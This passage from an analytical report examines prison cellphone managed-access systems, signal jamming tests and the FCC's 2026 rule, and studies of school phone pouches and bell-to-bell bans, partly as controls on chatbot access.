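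California then put more effort into keeping phones out. The Associated Press' *California attempts to thwart cellphone smuggling in prisons* described the state installing nearly 1,000 metal detectors, scanners and hidden cameras. The older systems still helped identify phones. In 2018 officials used information from them to obtain a warrant that made carriers shut off contraband phones, and they planned to seek more warrants. A phone contract from CDCR (2020), California's prison department, still listed managed access at 18 prisons.

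The halt left California with managed access at about half its prisons, so researchers could make nearly the comparison that earlier studies lacked. They could compare official call volumes at the two groups of prisons before and after each installation. If calls rose only at prisons with managed access, the system probably caused the increase. Researchers would have to allow for differences between the prisons, since the state may have started with those that had the most phones.

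### Cost and deployment

California originally estimated that managed access would cost $16.5 million to $33 million for 33 prisons, or $500,000 to $1 million each. Baltimore's system cost about $5.4 million for 700,000 square feet, or nearly $8 per square foot. A dense city site needs many small antennas, so Baltimore's cost is a poor guide to the cost at a rural prison. Grommon and colleagues could not obtain a figure for Parchman because the phone contractor owned the system and did not release detailed costs. Upgrades, staff time and signal checks add to the cost every year.

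The California Council on Science and Technology judged that thorough screening at every prison entrance would probably cost no more than managed access. Its members had watched people carry bags and large ice chests into California prisons without a proper search. Screening would also work against AI models that run on the phone itself, but not against phones delivered by drone.

Prisons often pay for managed access indirectly. Under California's six-year contract, Global Tel Link agreed to install and run the system in return for the revenue from prisoners' official calls, minus an annual fee of $800,000, according to Prison Phone Justice's *CDCR to Block Contraband Cell Phone Signals at all Facilities*. This gave the company a reason to make the blocking work, since every prisoner who gave up a contraband phone might become a customer. But prisoners and their families paid for the system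 through their calls, and if that keeps official calls expensive, it may increase demand for contraband phones. The arrangement can also hinder evaluation. Global Tel Link owned the system at Parchman, and the researchers could not get some of the data they wanted, partly because of the company's concerns about proprietary information.

Installation also depends on the carriers, which must agree to lease their frequencies. The company that built Parchman's system spent 18 months negotiating with the FCC and the carriers' lawyers. In 2017 the FCC simplified the process by approving leases immediately and requiring carriers to negotiate in good faith. Carriers generally prefer managed access to jamming because it lets approved and emergency calls through.

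By September 2025 the FCC had processed more than 1,900 leases in 31 states. Far fewer prisons have managed access, because each prison needs a separate lease from every carrier in its area. Parchman, for example, had at least four carriers. At that rate, 1,900 leases would cover about 475 prisons. The number with managed access is probably lower still, since the total includes leases for detection systems and may include some that have ended. The total also doesn't measure how many systems have kept up with changes in the carriers' networks.

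### Wi-Fi and satellite connections

Managed access cannot stop a phone from using Wi-Fi. *Detecting and Managing Cell Phone Contraband*, CJTTEC's technology guide for prisons, lists this as one of the main disadvantages. One response to the Commerce Department's 2010 inquiry estimated that keeping phones off the commercial cellular networks would stop 90 to 95 percent of illegal communications in a prison. The estimate was not based on measurements of a working system, and phones have gained many other ways to connect since then.

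A prisoner can reach a chatbot by Wi-Fi only through a network connected to the internet, such as a staff network whose password has leaked, a router in a building close to the fence or an approved phone whose owner shares its connection. Prisons that introduce tablets that use Wi-Fi would also have to keep contraband phones off the tablets' network. Staff can reduce the risk by securing the prison's own networks, but they do not control routers in nearby buildings.

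Phones can also connect directly to one another. The California council warned in 2012 that prisoners could use Wi-Fi and Bluetooth to send files between cells, over distances of up to hundreds of yards. A phone outside the managed access system's coverage could share its internet connection in the same way, so one gap might let several captured phones get online.

Satellites are a newer way around managed access, though the council had already listed satellite phones as a challenge for these systems. Some recent phones can send messages through a satellite without a tower nearby. Their signals are weak and need a fairly clear view of the sky, so a phone is more likely to connect in an exercise yard than in a cell. Managed access may still capture phones whose satellite service uses a carrier's ordinary frequencies, if the prison's own signal is stronger, but it would miss phones that use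 separate satellite frequencies.

A managed access system's log does not record how often prisoners connect by Wi-Fi or satellite, because that traffic never passes through the system. A fall in blocked attempts could therefore mean that prisoners had moved to Wi-Fi. Regulators have begun to consider these connections. The FCC's 2025 notice discussed jamming unlicensed frequencies, including those Wi-Fi uses, and frequencies covered by the agency's satellite rules, as well as the carriers' frequencies.

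## Jamming phone signals in prisons

A jammer transmits radio noise on phone frequencies so that nearby phones cannot hold a connection. It does not have to find or identify phones or imitate a carrier's network, so it avoids several of the problems of managed access. But it can't tell phones apart, so it blocks officers' phones as well as prisoners'. In the United States, only federal prisons could use jammers until November 2026, when the FCC opened the way for state and local prisons to use them. The main American evidence therefore comes from short engineering tests, which measured radio power rather than how much prisoners used their phones.

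### Why the nearest tower matters

A phone in a jammed cell receives its carrier's signal from a tower and the jammer's noise on top of it. Whether the phone can connect depends on how strong the noise is compared with the tower's signal at that spot. Engineers express the ratio in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB means a factor of ten, so 20 dB is a hundred times and 30 dB a thousand. Losses subtract on this scale:

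jamming margin at the phone = (jammer's power − losses on the way) − (tower's power − losses on the way).

Distance and walls cause most of the loss in a jammer's signal strength. With nothing in the way, the signal loses 20 × log₁₀(d₂/d₁) dB between distances d₁ and d₂ from the jammer. At 50 metres it is therefore 20 dB weaker than at 5 metres, with a hundredth of the power.

An outer wall helps to contain jamming because it weakens both the jammer's noise outside and the phone tower's signal inside. Suppose that a jammer stands inside a cell block whose outer wall takes 10 dB off any signal. Five metres from the jammer, the noise is a thousand times (30 dB) stronger than the tower's signal. Outside, 50 metres from the jammer, the noise is 20 dB weaker because of the distance and another 10 dB weaker because of the wall. The tower's signal is 10 dB stronger there because it no longer passes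 through the wall. The total change of 40 dB leaves the noise ten times weaker than the tower's signal.

A jammer covers a smaller area when a phone tower is nearby. Suppose a jammer in the open blocks phones up to 50 metres away when the tower is 2 kilometres off. With the tower only 200 metres off, the phone signal would be 20 dB stronger and the same jammer would block phones only up to 5 metres away. A carrier that builds a new tower beside a prison could therefore restore service in some prison cells even if the jammer is unchanged. At a remote prison with poor reception, a weak jammer reaches much further, and neighbours who barely have a signal are the most likely to lose it.

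Carriers also have towers in different places. A jammer strong enough to block the carrier with the nearest tower will reach ten times as far against a carrier whose tower is ten times as distant, unless the jammer's operator can set the power separately for each carrier's frequencies. A government can weaken the towers' signals instead of adding noise. In 2016 El Salvador made carriers shut down towers near its prisons, and people who lived nearby lost service too.

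The signal from one strong jammer fades slowly beyond the area it is meant to cover. If it has to reach cells 50 metres away, it will be only 3 dB weaker 20 metres beyond them, whereas the signal from a jammer that has to reach only 5 metres will be 14 dB weaker 20 metres further on. Micro-jamming therefore uses low-power jammers that each cover a small indoor area, such as a cell or part of a housing unit. A prison then needs many more jammers, and the noise outside grows with the number running at once.

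### Tests at Cumberland and Broad River

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's own use of radio frequencies, has measured jammers at two prisons. *Emission Measurements of a Contraband Wireless Device Jammer at a Federal Prison* (Sanders, Johnk and Drocella, 2018) describes tests of a jammer aimed at a single medium-security cell in the federal prison at Cumberland, Maryland, where the agency had also tested a jammer in 2010. The researchers took readings at two points in the cell and outside it, with the jammer on and off, in four bands that commercial carriers use. They also scanned a much wider range of frequencies, because a jammer can leak noise into bands that other services use. A test of one cell is a reasonable first step, but it can't show what happens when jammers cover a whole housing unit.

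The next test used a larger installation of 14 jammers, which a private company set up temporarily in 2019 in a maximum-security housing unit at Broad River Correctional Institution, a state prison in South Carolina. The state could not legally jam phones, so the test ran under a temporary federal authorisation. Federal prison staff were in control, and some state employees were deputised as federal officers. The Justice Department also had to coordinate with local carriers beforehand.

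*Emission Measurements of a Contraband Wireless Device Jammer at a State Prison* (Sanders, Sanders and Carroll, 2019) describes a system in which each jammer normally stays off until a paired receiver picks up what seems to be a contraband phone. It then transmits for a minute or two and stops. Ideally only one jammer runs on any frequency at a time, which limits the noise that escapes from the building.

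The engineers could not test this automatic mode, because it would have required more complex equipment than they could bring into a prison. They ran one of the 14 jammers continuously instead, and compared its signal with the carriers' signals at three points:

| Measuring point | Strength of the jammer's signal compared with the carriers' |
|---|---|
| Indoors, near the main entrance to the cell block | 35 to 40 dB higher (about 3,000 to 10,000 times) |
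| Outdoors, 20 and 40 metres from the building | 0 to 10 dB higher (1 to 10 times) |

Sanders and colleagues concluded that the jammer would probably block phone service in some area indoors. They could not determine whether it was stronger than necessary and so disrupted phones outside.

The outdoor readings do not show that the prison's neighbours would lose service, since a point 40 metres from a housing unit may still be well inside the fence. In free space, the noise would be roughly 20 dB weaker at 400 metres than at 40. If the carriers' signals stayed the same, the noise would be 10 to 20 dB weaker than those signals. But the test ran only one jammer. If all 14 transmitted on the same frequency and reached an outdoor point equally strongly, the noise there would be about 11 dB higher. The automatic mode should usually prevent this, but several jammers might often run together in a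 prison with as many contraband phones as Lee.

Turning a jammer down reduces the noise inside and outside by the same number of decibels. To know whether a prison can find a suitable setting, engineers need two thresholds. Let a be the jamming margin that reliably blocks a phone, and b the margin at which noise begins to harm service. Sanders and colleagues expect b to be lower than a, since noise can degrade a connection without cutting it off. A suitable setting exists only if

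margin in the worst-covered cell − margin at the most exposed point outside ≥ a − b.

At the points measured at Broad River, the difference was between 25 and 40 dB. If a is 10 dB and b is −10 dB, the required difference is 20 dB. Broad River would meet that requirement, but the operator would have to turn the jammer down by 20 dB to satisfy both thresholds. The margin would then be 15 to 20 dB at the indoor point and −20 to −10 dB outside. These thresholds are only an illustration, because Sanders and colleagues knew of no accepted value for either.

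### What the tests left open

The missing thresholds also make simple demonstrations hard to interpret. An official may turn on a jammer and find that a phone in a cell can't make a call but a phone outside can. Sanders and colleagues call this kind of evidence anecdotal. The phone outside may have a degraded connection even though its call went through, and a few calls cannot show how often others would fail. Sanders and colleagues recommend using laboratory experiments and modelling to set the thresholds, combined with measurements of the carriers' signals at each prison and of how radio waves travel through the building.

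Each prison needs its own measurements because results from one may not apply to another. Buildings differ in how much they weaken signals, and jammers differ in what they transmit. Even at Broad River, the indoor reading came from near the entrance to the cell block rather than from inside the cells, which had steel doors, reinforced concrete walls and a small window each. The jamming noise may have been weaker there than at the entrance, and a phone held near a window may receive more of the tower's signal.

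The jammer also covered only four bands, all below 2.2 gigahertz. Carriers have since begun to use higher frequencies for 5G, and Wi-Fi runs on higher frequencies too. Like managed access, jamming therefore needs an update whenever carriers open a new band. Until it gets one, a phone that supports the new band may work normally.

A one-day test also gives prisoners no chance to adapt. Over several months, prisoners in a jammed unit could look for rooms where the jamming is weak, buy phones that use other frequencies, or wait for equipment to fail. Only a longer trial would show how many succeed. The Australian state of New South Wales began one at its Lithgow prison in 2013, but counts of confiscated phones would be no better evidence of success there than they are in the United States.

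Jamming can be even harder to evaluate than managed access because jamming itself produces no log of blocked calls. A receiver that triggers the jammer could record each activation, but not whether someone was trying to make a call or the phone was just searching for a network. Neither this record nor a managed access log would show how many calls got through. Test phones and call volumes on official lines would give better evidence for both systems.

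Evidence on how well jamming blocks calls would still be a poor guide to how well it blocks AI use. A voice call needs a fairly steady connection throughout, but a question to a chatbot takes very little data, and the phone can try again if the first attempt fails. At the edge of a jammed area, calls might therefore be impossible while an occasional chatbot exchange gets through. A test of jamming as a control on AI would have to count completed chatbot exchanges and exclude on-device models, which jamming doesn't affect.

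### How jamming became legal for states

Section 333 of the Communications Act bars people from interfering with authorised radio communications. Kinnard reported that state attorneys general, led by Alan Wilson of South Carolina, first asked Congress to change the law, without success. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas repeatedly introduced the Cellphone Jamming Reform Act.

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, argued that the agency could solve the problem without Congress. He reasons that the law protects only authorised communications, so the FCC can remove the obstacle by ruling that contraband phone use isn't authorised, Broadband Breakfast reported. The FCC proposed this in September 2025 and adopted it in the November 2026 vote. The order creates a new category of unauthorised signals that includes those from contraband phones, according to Neenan.

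Under the FCC's 2025 proposal, a prison would negotiate with carriers in good faith and could apply for an "overlay" licence to operate a jammer in part of a carrier's service area. A carrier would not be liable if a contraband phone still connected to its network, unless the carrier had failed to negotiate in good faith, according to Prison Legal News' *FCC Issues Proposed Rule Permitting Cellphone Jammers*. Every jammer would also have to pass the FCC's equipment approval process (FCC, 2025). Broad River's test jammer had no such approval, and no certification standard for jammers existed in 2019.

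Under the order adopted in 2026, a prison system must apply separately for each prison before it starts jamming, with a plan that explains how the jammers will work and shows that they won't disrupt legitimate service outside, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *FCC Approves State Prison Cellphone Jamming To Curb Contraband* (2026). The FCC will review each application individually. The rule allows prisons to jam phones but does not require it, as Keith (2026) noted in *FCC to Vote on Prison Cell Phone Jamming Rule Thursday, Carr Says* the day before the vote.

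South Carolina's first application will probably be for Broad River, the site of the 2019 test. Before the vote, the state's corrections director said it was ready to start jamming inside prisoners' living quarters as soon as the FCC approved (Washington, 2026, *FCC move could allow South Carolina prisons to jam illegal cellphones*). Starting there is sensible because weaker jammers can cover a small area without affecting offices and gates. But prisoners could still use their phones where they work or exercise.

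AT&T, Verizon and CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, have argued that the FCC lacks the authority to let states jam phone signals in prisons, according to *Sen. Cotton, Rep. Kustoff Pressure FCC's Carr to Allow Mobile Phone Jamming* (Office of Rep. David Kustoff, 2026). Carr expects the courts to uphold the rule (Hearn, *Carr Confident Courts Will Back FCC on Cell Phone Jamming*, 2026).

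Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, voted for both the proposal and the final rule but had doubts about jamming. In a statement on the proposal, Gomez (2025) supported the aim of fighting crime organised on contraband phones. But she pointed out that the Communications Act expressly forbids interfering with authorised signals, and that the commission had prohibited jamming since its creation.

Carr's reading is easiest to defend if a jammer affects only contraband phones. Even if the law doesn't protect a prisoner's call, it still protects an officer's call in the same corridor and a neighbour's call outside, and the same noise may disrupt all three. A prison could reduce the problem by keeping employees' phones out of the housing unit, but it can't do the same for people beyond the fence. A court might therefore have to consider how well the jamming is confined to the prison, as well as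 what the statute means.

The order also does not help schools or exam boards that want to block chatbots. The 2025 proposal aimed to confine jammers to correctional facilities, and the FCC's new treatment of contraband phones does not make a student's own phone unauthorised.

### Emergency calls and people nearby

Unlike a managed access system, a jammer can't let emergency calls through, because it stops phones from communicating with any tower on the jammed frequencies. Officers may still have radios and landlines, but a visiting nurse or contractor may have only a mobile phone. A prisoner who sees an assault or a fire when no officer is near might also have no other quick way to call for help. Prisons could reduce this risk by fitting alarm buttons in the jammed areas.

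On November 12, 2026, a week before the vote, CTIA asked the FCC to strengthen the safeguards in the draft order. It warned that jammers could disrupt calls to 911, the American emergency number, and emergency alerts sent to phones. It also reported that recent testing at a South Carolina prison had shown interference with lawful communications inside and outside the prison, according to Keith (2026), in *Wireless Industry Seeks Changes to FCC's Proposed Prison Phone Jamming Rules*. CTIA represents companies that opposed jamming from the start, so its account should be checked independently. But it is plausible, because a single jammer at Broad River produced noise at least as strong as the carriers' signals 40 metres outside the building.

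Newsradio WFLA Orlando reported that Gomez was also concerned about emergency calls and home security systems. Some of the harm might go unnoticed. If jamming stops a security system that uses a mobile connection from reporting a burglary, the owner may find out only afterwards. Someone who misses an emergency alert may never know that the authorities sent one.

Jamming may produce fewer complaints than managed access because its source is harder to recognise. The farmer near Parchman heard a recorded warning that made the source of the problem obvious, whereas a jammed phone just appears to have poor reception, and its owner may blame the carrier. The notices that prisons must give nearby communities should help residents recognise the cause, but few complaints would still be weak evidence that the noise stays inside the prison.

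State officials reply that precise jamming can target particular areas of a prison with little risk to service outside it. The FCC's testing requirement is also strict as written, but its effect depends on how engineers define a disruption. If they count only dropped calls, a jammer could pass while slowing data connections or making calls harder to hear. They would also need to test with every jammer that might run at the same time, and in places where each carrier's signal is weakest.

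A jammer that passes the test could still start to disrupt neighbours' phones later, even with no fault or change inside the prison. If a carrier moved a tower farther away, for example, its signal near the prison would weaken and the jammer could interfere with more of its customers' phones. Prisons with jammers would therefore need to check signals in the surrounding area regularly, as Parchman did for managed access.

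Gomez was also concerned that the proposal would permit jamming and jamming equipment outside the federal government, according to Prison Legal News. A legal market could make jammers easier for other buyers to get. Equipment approval and sales limits might help, but only if manufacturers and resellers comply.

### Whether prisons need jamming as well as managed access

Prison officials want to jam phone signals because contraband phones can get people killed. The Georgia Attorney General's Office described an imprisoned gang leader who used one to order an attack that killed an 88-year-old veteran. Another imprisoned gang leader ordered a drive-by shooting that killed two 13-year-old boys. Georgia's prisons seized more than 15,500 phones in one year, which is further evidence that Carr's national total is too low.

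These cases show how much harm one call can do, but not that jamming would have stopped the calls. A prisoner planning an attack may try harder to find a gap than someone who wants to ring home. Hearn reported that Carr himself said jamming would not be a "silver bullet". Officials could still reasonably want it as an additional control, since each control may stop some calls that the others miss.

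The industry's main answer is that prisons already have better tools. In comments to the FCC, CTIA cited the "proven effectiveness and superiority" of current measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industries Opposed to FCC Prison Jamming Proposal* (2026). The Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents equipment makers, drew a similar contrast. TIA (2025) called the existing systems surgical and jamming blunt. The two kinds of system differ in several ways:

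| | Managed access | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Approved phones | Connect normally | Fail in the jammed area |
| Emergency calls | Go through | Fail in the jammed area |
| New carrier frequencies | Need an upgrade | Need an upgrade |
| Identifying phones for disabling | Records handset numbers | Noise alone identifies nothing |
| Main risk to neighbours | Captures their phones | Drowns their signal |

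Managed access is clearly better than jamming for legitimate users, but the evidence from Parchman and California does not prove that it works against contraband phones. CTIA can fairly claim that managed access causes less collateral harm than jamming for the same amount of blocking, but it would need a comparison of the two in similar buildings to claim that managed access also blocks more calls.

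Jamming may be cheaper for a prison than managed access because it needs no imitation network and no list of approved phones. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in its *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026) that this price is misleading, and that the FCC should compare a well-targeted managed access system with an equally well-targeted jamming system. A jammer that also blocks phones outside the prison may have a lower price only because law-abiding people nearby bear part of the burden.

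This comparison favours managed access where homes stand close to the prison, because precise jamming there would require many weak jammers and frequent signal checks. At an isolated prison with thick walls, jamming could be cheaper even after counting those costs. Neighbours could still be affected, though, because rural phone signals are often weak and so easier to disrupt. A prison would need to measure signals along nearby roads and at the closest homes before it could estimate the full cost.

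Jamming could also interfere with the other controls. A managed access system transmits on the carriers' frequencies, so a jammer on those frequencies would block the system's signal too. Detection systems that only receive signals might find fewer phones, because a phone that can't pick up a tower's signal generally doesn't try to register with the tower. If jamming covers a housing unit continuously, officials in South Carolina may have to choose between blocking phones immediately and identifying them so that carriers can disable them permanently. A jammer that switches on only when a phone transmits would reduce this conflict, because its receiver could also help to locate the phone.

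Trade groups and companies suggested small-scale trials before a wider rollout, Broadband Breakfast reported. Such trials are possible because a separate application is required for each prison. South Carolina could measure carriers' signals, official calls and how often test phones work at Broad River for several months before it turns on the jammers and for at least a year afterwards. It could take the same measurements at a similar prison that relies on detecting and disabling phones. If test phones worked less often at Broad River and official calls rose more, jamming would probably be the reason, provided that searches and call prices had not changed at only one of the prisons.

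## Locking students' phones away during the school day

American schools cannot legally jam phone signals, so their bans target the phone itself, which also puts any AI model stored on it out of reach. At least 40 states and the District of Columbia have banned or restricted phones during the school day since 2023 (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*), but many of these bans only tell students to keep their phones out of sight.

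### From bags to pouches

Phone bans differ in when they apply and where the phone stays. A bell-to-bell ban covers the whole school day, including lunch and breaks, while weaker bans cover only lessons. Schools combine these with several ways of storing phones:

| Where the phone stays | What staff do each day | How a student can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| In a bag or pocket, out of sight (a "no-show" rule) | Every teacher watches for phones, reminds students and confiscates | Take the phone out when nobody is looking |
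| In a box or rack in the classroom | Each teacher collects phones and returns them after the lesson | Use the phone between lessons, or hand in an old one |
| In a locker | Staff check that phones go in, and keep students away from the lockers | Visit the locker, or never put the phone in |
| In the school office | Staff collect, store and return hundreds of phones | Hand in an old phone |
| In a lockable pouch that the student carries | Staff check each pouch in the morning, and students unlock it on a magnetic base when they leave | Seal an old phone inside, or force the pouch open |

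No-show rules are the easiest to introduce and the most common. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from February 2026 in which 49 percent of American middle and high school students had such a rule. Another 16 percent had to use lockers, 8 percent had lockable pouches, and 39 percent of all students surveyed said their school had a bell-to-bell ban.

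Other surveys find more bell-to-bell bans. Youth Policy Lab's *First-of-its-kind national educator survey reveals both promise and peril* (2026) reports that 74 percent of schools in a national teacher survey had one in 2025–26, up from 60 percent a year earlier. But that survey included elementary schools, and only about half of its high schools had one.

Schools can carry out the same national law in very different ways. The Netherlands restricted phones in secondary school lessons in January 2024, but Dutch teenagers in *In the moment, out of reach?* described a wide range of rules. About 35 percent had to leave their phones in lockers all day, 24 percent handed them in and 16 percent only had to keep them out of sight during lessons. Another 11 percent knew of no explicit rule.

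No-show rules depend on teachers noticing phones in every lesson. In *Cell Phone School Policies*, Rapaport, Saavedra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 364 American teenagers for the University of Southern California in autumn 2025. Two-thirds said most or all of their teachers reminded students not to use their devices, while 61 percent said none of their teachers collected devices before class. Pouches move much of this work to the school entrance, but teachers in schools that locked phones away still had to police them in class.

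### How the pouch study worked

The largest study of lockable pouches, by Allcott and colleagues, came out in the spring of 2026. No official record lists which American schools restrict phones or when they started, so the team obtained sales records from Yondr, the leading pouch maker, covering 4,607 public schools that had bought pouches since 2014. The main analysis used middle and high schools that started using pouches in the school years ending in 2023, 2024 or 2025, excluding those with doubtful starting dates. The team published its analysis plan before estimating any effects.

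They could not simply compare schools with and without pouches, because the two groups differ. In the test-score data, 58 percent of pouch schools were urban, against 27 percent of the others, and the pouch schools had lower scores to begin with. The researchers therefore compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of pouches = change at pouch schools − change at similar schools without pouches.

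If the share of students suspended in a year rose from 3 to 3.6 percent at schools that started using pouches, and from 3 to 3.1 percent at similar schools over the same period, the estimated effect would be 0.5 percentage points. Because schools started in different years, which economists call a staggered design, the researchers made this calculation separately for the schools that started in each year, measuring from the year before the pouches arrived, and then averaged the results.

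For test scores, the comparison group was about 43,000 schools that had not started using pouches by 2025. The researchers weighted these schools so that as a group they resembled the pouch schools in size, location, racial mix and local poverty. As a check, they also compared the pouch schools with only those schools that adopted pouches later. These schools may be a fairer comparison because they wanted pouches too, but there are far fewer of them.

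The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without pouches. Nobody can prove that, but most outcomes followed similar trends in the two groups before the pouches arrived. Students' attention in class was an exception, so the results for attention are less reliable.

### How much phone use fell

Teachers at schools that lock phones in pouches reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 percent to 13 percent. Phone location signals from inside school buildings fell much less, by about 16 percent in the first year. Allcott and colleagues put the drop by the third year at roughly 30 percent, but their estimate is just under 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to about 26 percent.

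The location signals come from a company that records where a phone is when certain apps ask for its location, usually while someone is using the app. The researchers looked at signals between 10 and 11 in the morning, when most students are in lessons, and subtracted weekend and night-time activity. But they could not separate students' phones from those of teachers and office staff, which are not locked in pouches. Suppose students produced 40 of every 100 signals before the pouches. If the total then fell by 30 and adults' signals stayed the same, students' signals fell from 40 to 10, or by 75 percent. A phone left on inside a pouch may also keep sending signals. Allcott and colleagues therefore treat the fall in signals as a conservative lower bound on the fall in student use.

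The teachers' figures probably err in the other direction. Teachers can't see every phone under a desk, and they had to recall how common phone use was before the change. Their satisfaction with the school's phone policy rose from 26 to 75 percent, which may have biased their memories. The pouch schools in the teacher survey were also in less urban, better-off areas than pouch schools in general.

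Phone use was also falling at schools without pouches, many of which had introduced milder rules. Teachers there reported an average drop of 25 percentage points in classroom use, compared with 48 points at pouch schools. If the pouch schools could have achieved the same 25-point drop with milder rules, the pouches added only 23 points.

By the teachers' figures, 61 percent of students used phones before the pouches and 13 percent still did afterwards. If the 61 percent were all the students who wanted to use phones, roughly a fifth of them got past the ban. This estimate counts students rather than uses, so someone who used to scroll through every lesson and now checks a phone once a day still counts as a user, but it leaves out any use that teachers missed.

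### Suspensions, well-being and test scores

Allcott and colleagues also measured the effects on students' behaviour, mood and learning. The table gives some effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely students differ from one another.

| Outcome | First year | Third year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | About 16% higher | No clear change | About 11% higher |
| Attendance rate | 0.19 percentage points lower | No clear change | No clear change |
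| Well-being reported by students | About 0.2 SD lower | About 0.16 SD higher | No clear change |
| Attention in class reported by students | No clear change | Lower, but unreliable | No clear change |
| Online bullying that students expected | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Test scores | No clear change | No clear change | 0.002 SD lower, close to zero |

The rise in suspensions is large in relative terms, but schools suspend few students. Using California's figures, Allcott and colleagues convert the average increase of 11 percent into 0.33 percentage points, which implies that about 3 percent of students were suspended before the change. At a school of 1,000 students, a 16 percent rise would mean about five more suspended students in the first year. Some of the additional suspensions may have been for breaking the new phone rule, and others for disrupting lessons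 in other ways once students had no phone to occupy them.

The dip and recovery in well-being may have happened at different schools. The third-year figure comes only from schools that started using the pouches in 2023, and those schools had seen little change in their first year. The first-year dip came mainly from schools that started later, and the study's data end before their third year. The figures therefore don't establish that students disliked the pouches at first and then got used to them.

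A second USC survey gives some support to the idea that students adjust. In *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*, Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff (2026) report that 48 percent of teenagers said in October 2025 that their school's phone rules made them less happy, and 27 percent said so by May 2026. However, most of these teenagers did not have pouches, and they were giving their opinion of the rules rather than answering general questions about their mood.

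On test scores, Allcott and colleagues can rule out an average gain larger than about 0.008 SD. High schools did slightly better in maths, by 0.024 SD, and middle schools did slightly worse overall. The middle-school loss disappeared when the researchers compared those schools only with later adopters. Barshay reported that a study by Harvard University and the testing organisation NWEA, published in November 2026, used individual students' scores instead of school averages and found a gain of 0.0087 SD. The two estimates are nearly the same, but the research teams disagree more about whether the effect matters. The Harvard team converted its result into one to two weeks of extra learning a year, and its lead author, Tom Kane, argued that this was good value for pouches costing about $25.

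Incomplete enforcement does not seem to explain the small gains. Allcott and colleagues calculated the effect of a perfect ban, assuming that test scores rise in proportion to the fall in phone use. It would raise scores by at most 0.01 SD if pouches cut student phone use by 80 percent, and by at most 0.04 SD if they cut it by only 20 percent. Brian Jacob, a co-author, suggested in an interview with the University of Michigan's Ford School that students may have turned to older distractions such as passing notes and daydreaming.

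Test scores are a poor measure of whether a location-based ban on AI works, and the fall in phone use is a more useful one. A pouch could stop every student from using a chatbot on a phone in class without raising anyone's score, because students might daydream instead.

### What students admit to under full bans

Most teenagers under bell-to-bell bans still use their phones at school, although the first USC survey doesn't show that they all do so every day. Rapaport and colleagues compared each teenager's own phone use with the school's rule:

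| Reported phone use | Bell-to-bell ban | Ban during lessons only |
|---|---|---|
| Never at school | 35% | 4% |
| Only outside class | 23% | 42% |
| In class | 41% | 55% |

Nearly two-thirds of the teenagers under a bell-to-bell ban were therefore breaking it at least occasionally. The survey included only about 200 teenagers under such a ban, so each percentage could easily be off by seven points or more. Students may also understate their own use. Only 25 percent said they sometimes or often used a device when they weren't supposed to, but 46 percent said their friends did.

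These figures are weak evidence about pouches, because a bell-to-bell ban can let students keep their phones with them. Only 26 percent of all the teenagers surveyed had to lock their devices away, so the survey mostly measures how well students obey a rule while they still have their phones.

Bell-to-bell bans also made the least difference in core academic classes, where schools would most want them to work. Saavedra, Rapaport and Silver (2026) reported in *Survey: Parents and teens support school cellphone bans* that about a quarter of students admitted using their phones in these classes, whether the ban was bell-to-bell or weaker. The gaps were larger at lunch and between lessons, when weaker bans let students use their phones anyway.

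Enforcement then slipped during the year. Silver and colleagues found that between October and May, the share of students using phones in core classes rose from 25 to 35 percent under bell-to-bell bans and from 32 to over 50 percent under weaker ones. About 44 percent of teenagers said their teachers had become less strict. A simpler explanation is that teachers grew tired of enforcing the rules, though students may also have learned ways around them.

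At pouch schools, by contrast, phone signals fell further in the second and third years. Pouches may hold up better because they depend less on each teacher's vigilance. But the third-year figure again comes only from schools that started in 2023, which may have been unusually committed. Yearly averages could also hide a rise in use between autumn and spring.

Software on students' phones could avoid the problem of students understating their use, but the available logs cover teenagers in general rather than those under full bans:

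- The University of Washington's *Study: Teens use cellphones for an hour a day at school* describes logs from 640 Android users aged 13 to 18, who averaged 1.16 hours during school hours between 2022 and 2024.
- Parental monitoring software on the phones of more than 11,000 students recorded nearly an hour per school day in 2024–25, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2025).
- Telzer and Burnell, in *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control*, logged iPhone use by 79 young people in the southeastern United States. They averaged 2.22 hours per school day and checked their phones 64 times, according to epocrates' *Smartphone use fills one third of school day for U.S. youths* (2026).

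A better test would compare phone logs from students at pouch schools with those from students at similar schools that only require phones to be kept out of sight. Researchers would need logs from every phone a student has, because a student could seal an old handset in the pouch and use another one, and the old handset's log would show no use.

The surveys are also likely to miss some AI use. The USC researchers counted only non-academic uses in class, and the teacher survey asked about personal use. A student who photographs a worksheet and asks a chatbot for the answers might not consider that non-academic or personal. A pouch would also prevent this, provided the student has no other device. But many students have a school laptop, and teachers in the Youth Policy Lab's survey estimated that a third of students used laptops for personal purposes, regardless of the school's phone rule.

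### Whether weaker bans can work

English schools offer some evidence that a rule to keep phones in bags can work well. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 secondary schools. Twenty of the schools banned recreational phone use all day, and 16 of those had pupils keep their phones switched off in their bags. The other ten allowed phones at least at certain times or in certain areas. The median pupil reported about 10 minutes of phone use during the school day at schools with bans, and an hour at the others.

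That is a much bigger difference than in the USC survey, where the average estimate ranged only from 1.3 to 1.6 hours under different rules. English schools may enforce their bans more firmly. Pupils there may also be more reluctant to admit breaking a rule, since they filled in the survey at school with a member of staff present. Goodyear and colleagues had asked pupils to copy usage figures from their phones, but nearly a third had more time recorded for social media than for the phone as a whole, so the researchers used pupils' own estimates instead.

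Pupils at the English schools with bans spent no less time on their phones over a whole weekday, perhaps because they made up for the lost time at home. This is a serious failure for someone hoping to improve teenagers' mental health, and the study found no difference in well-being. Unchanged total use would not count against a location-based ban on AI, which does not restrict use at home.

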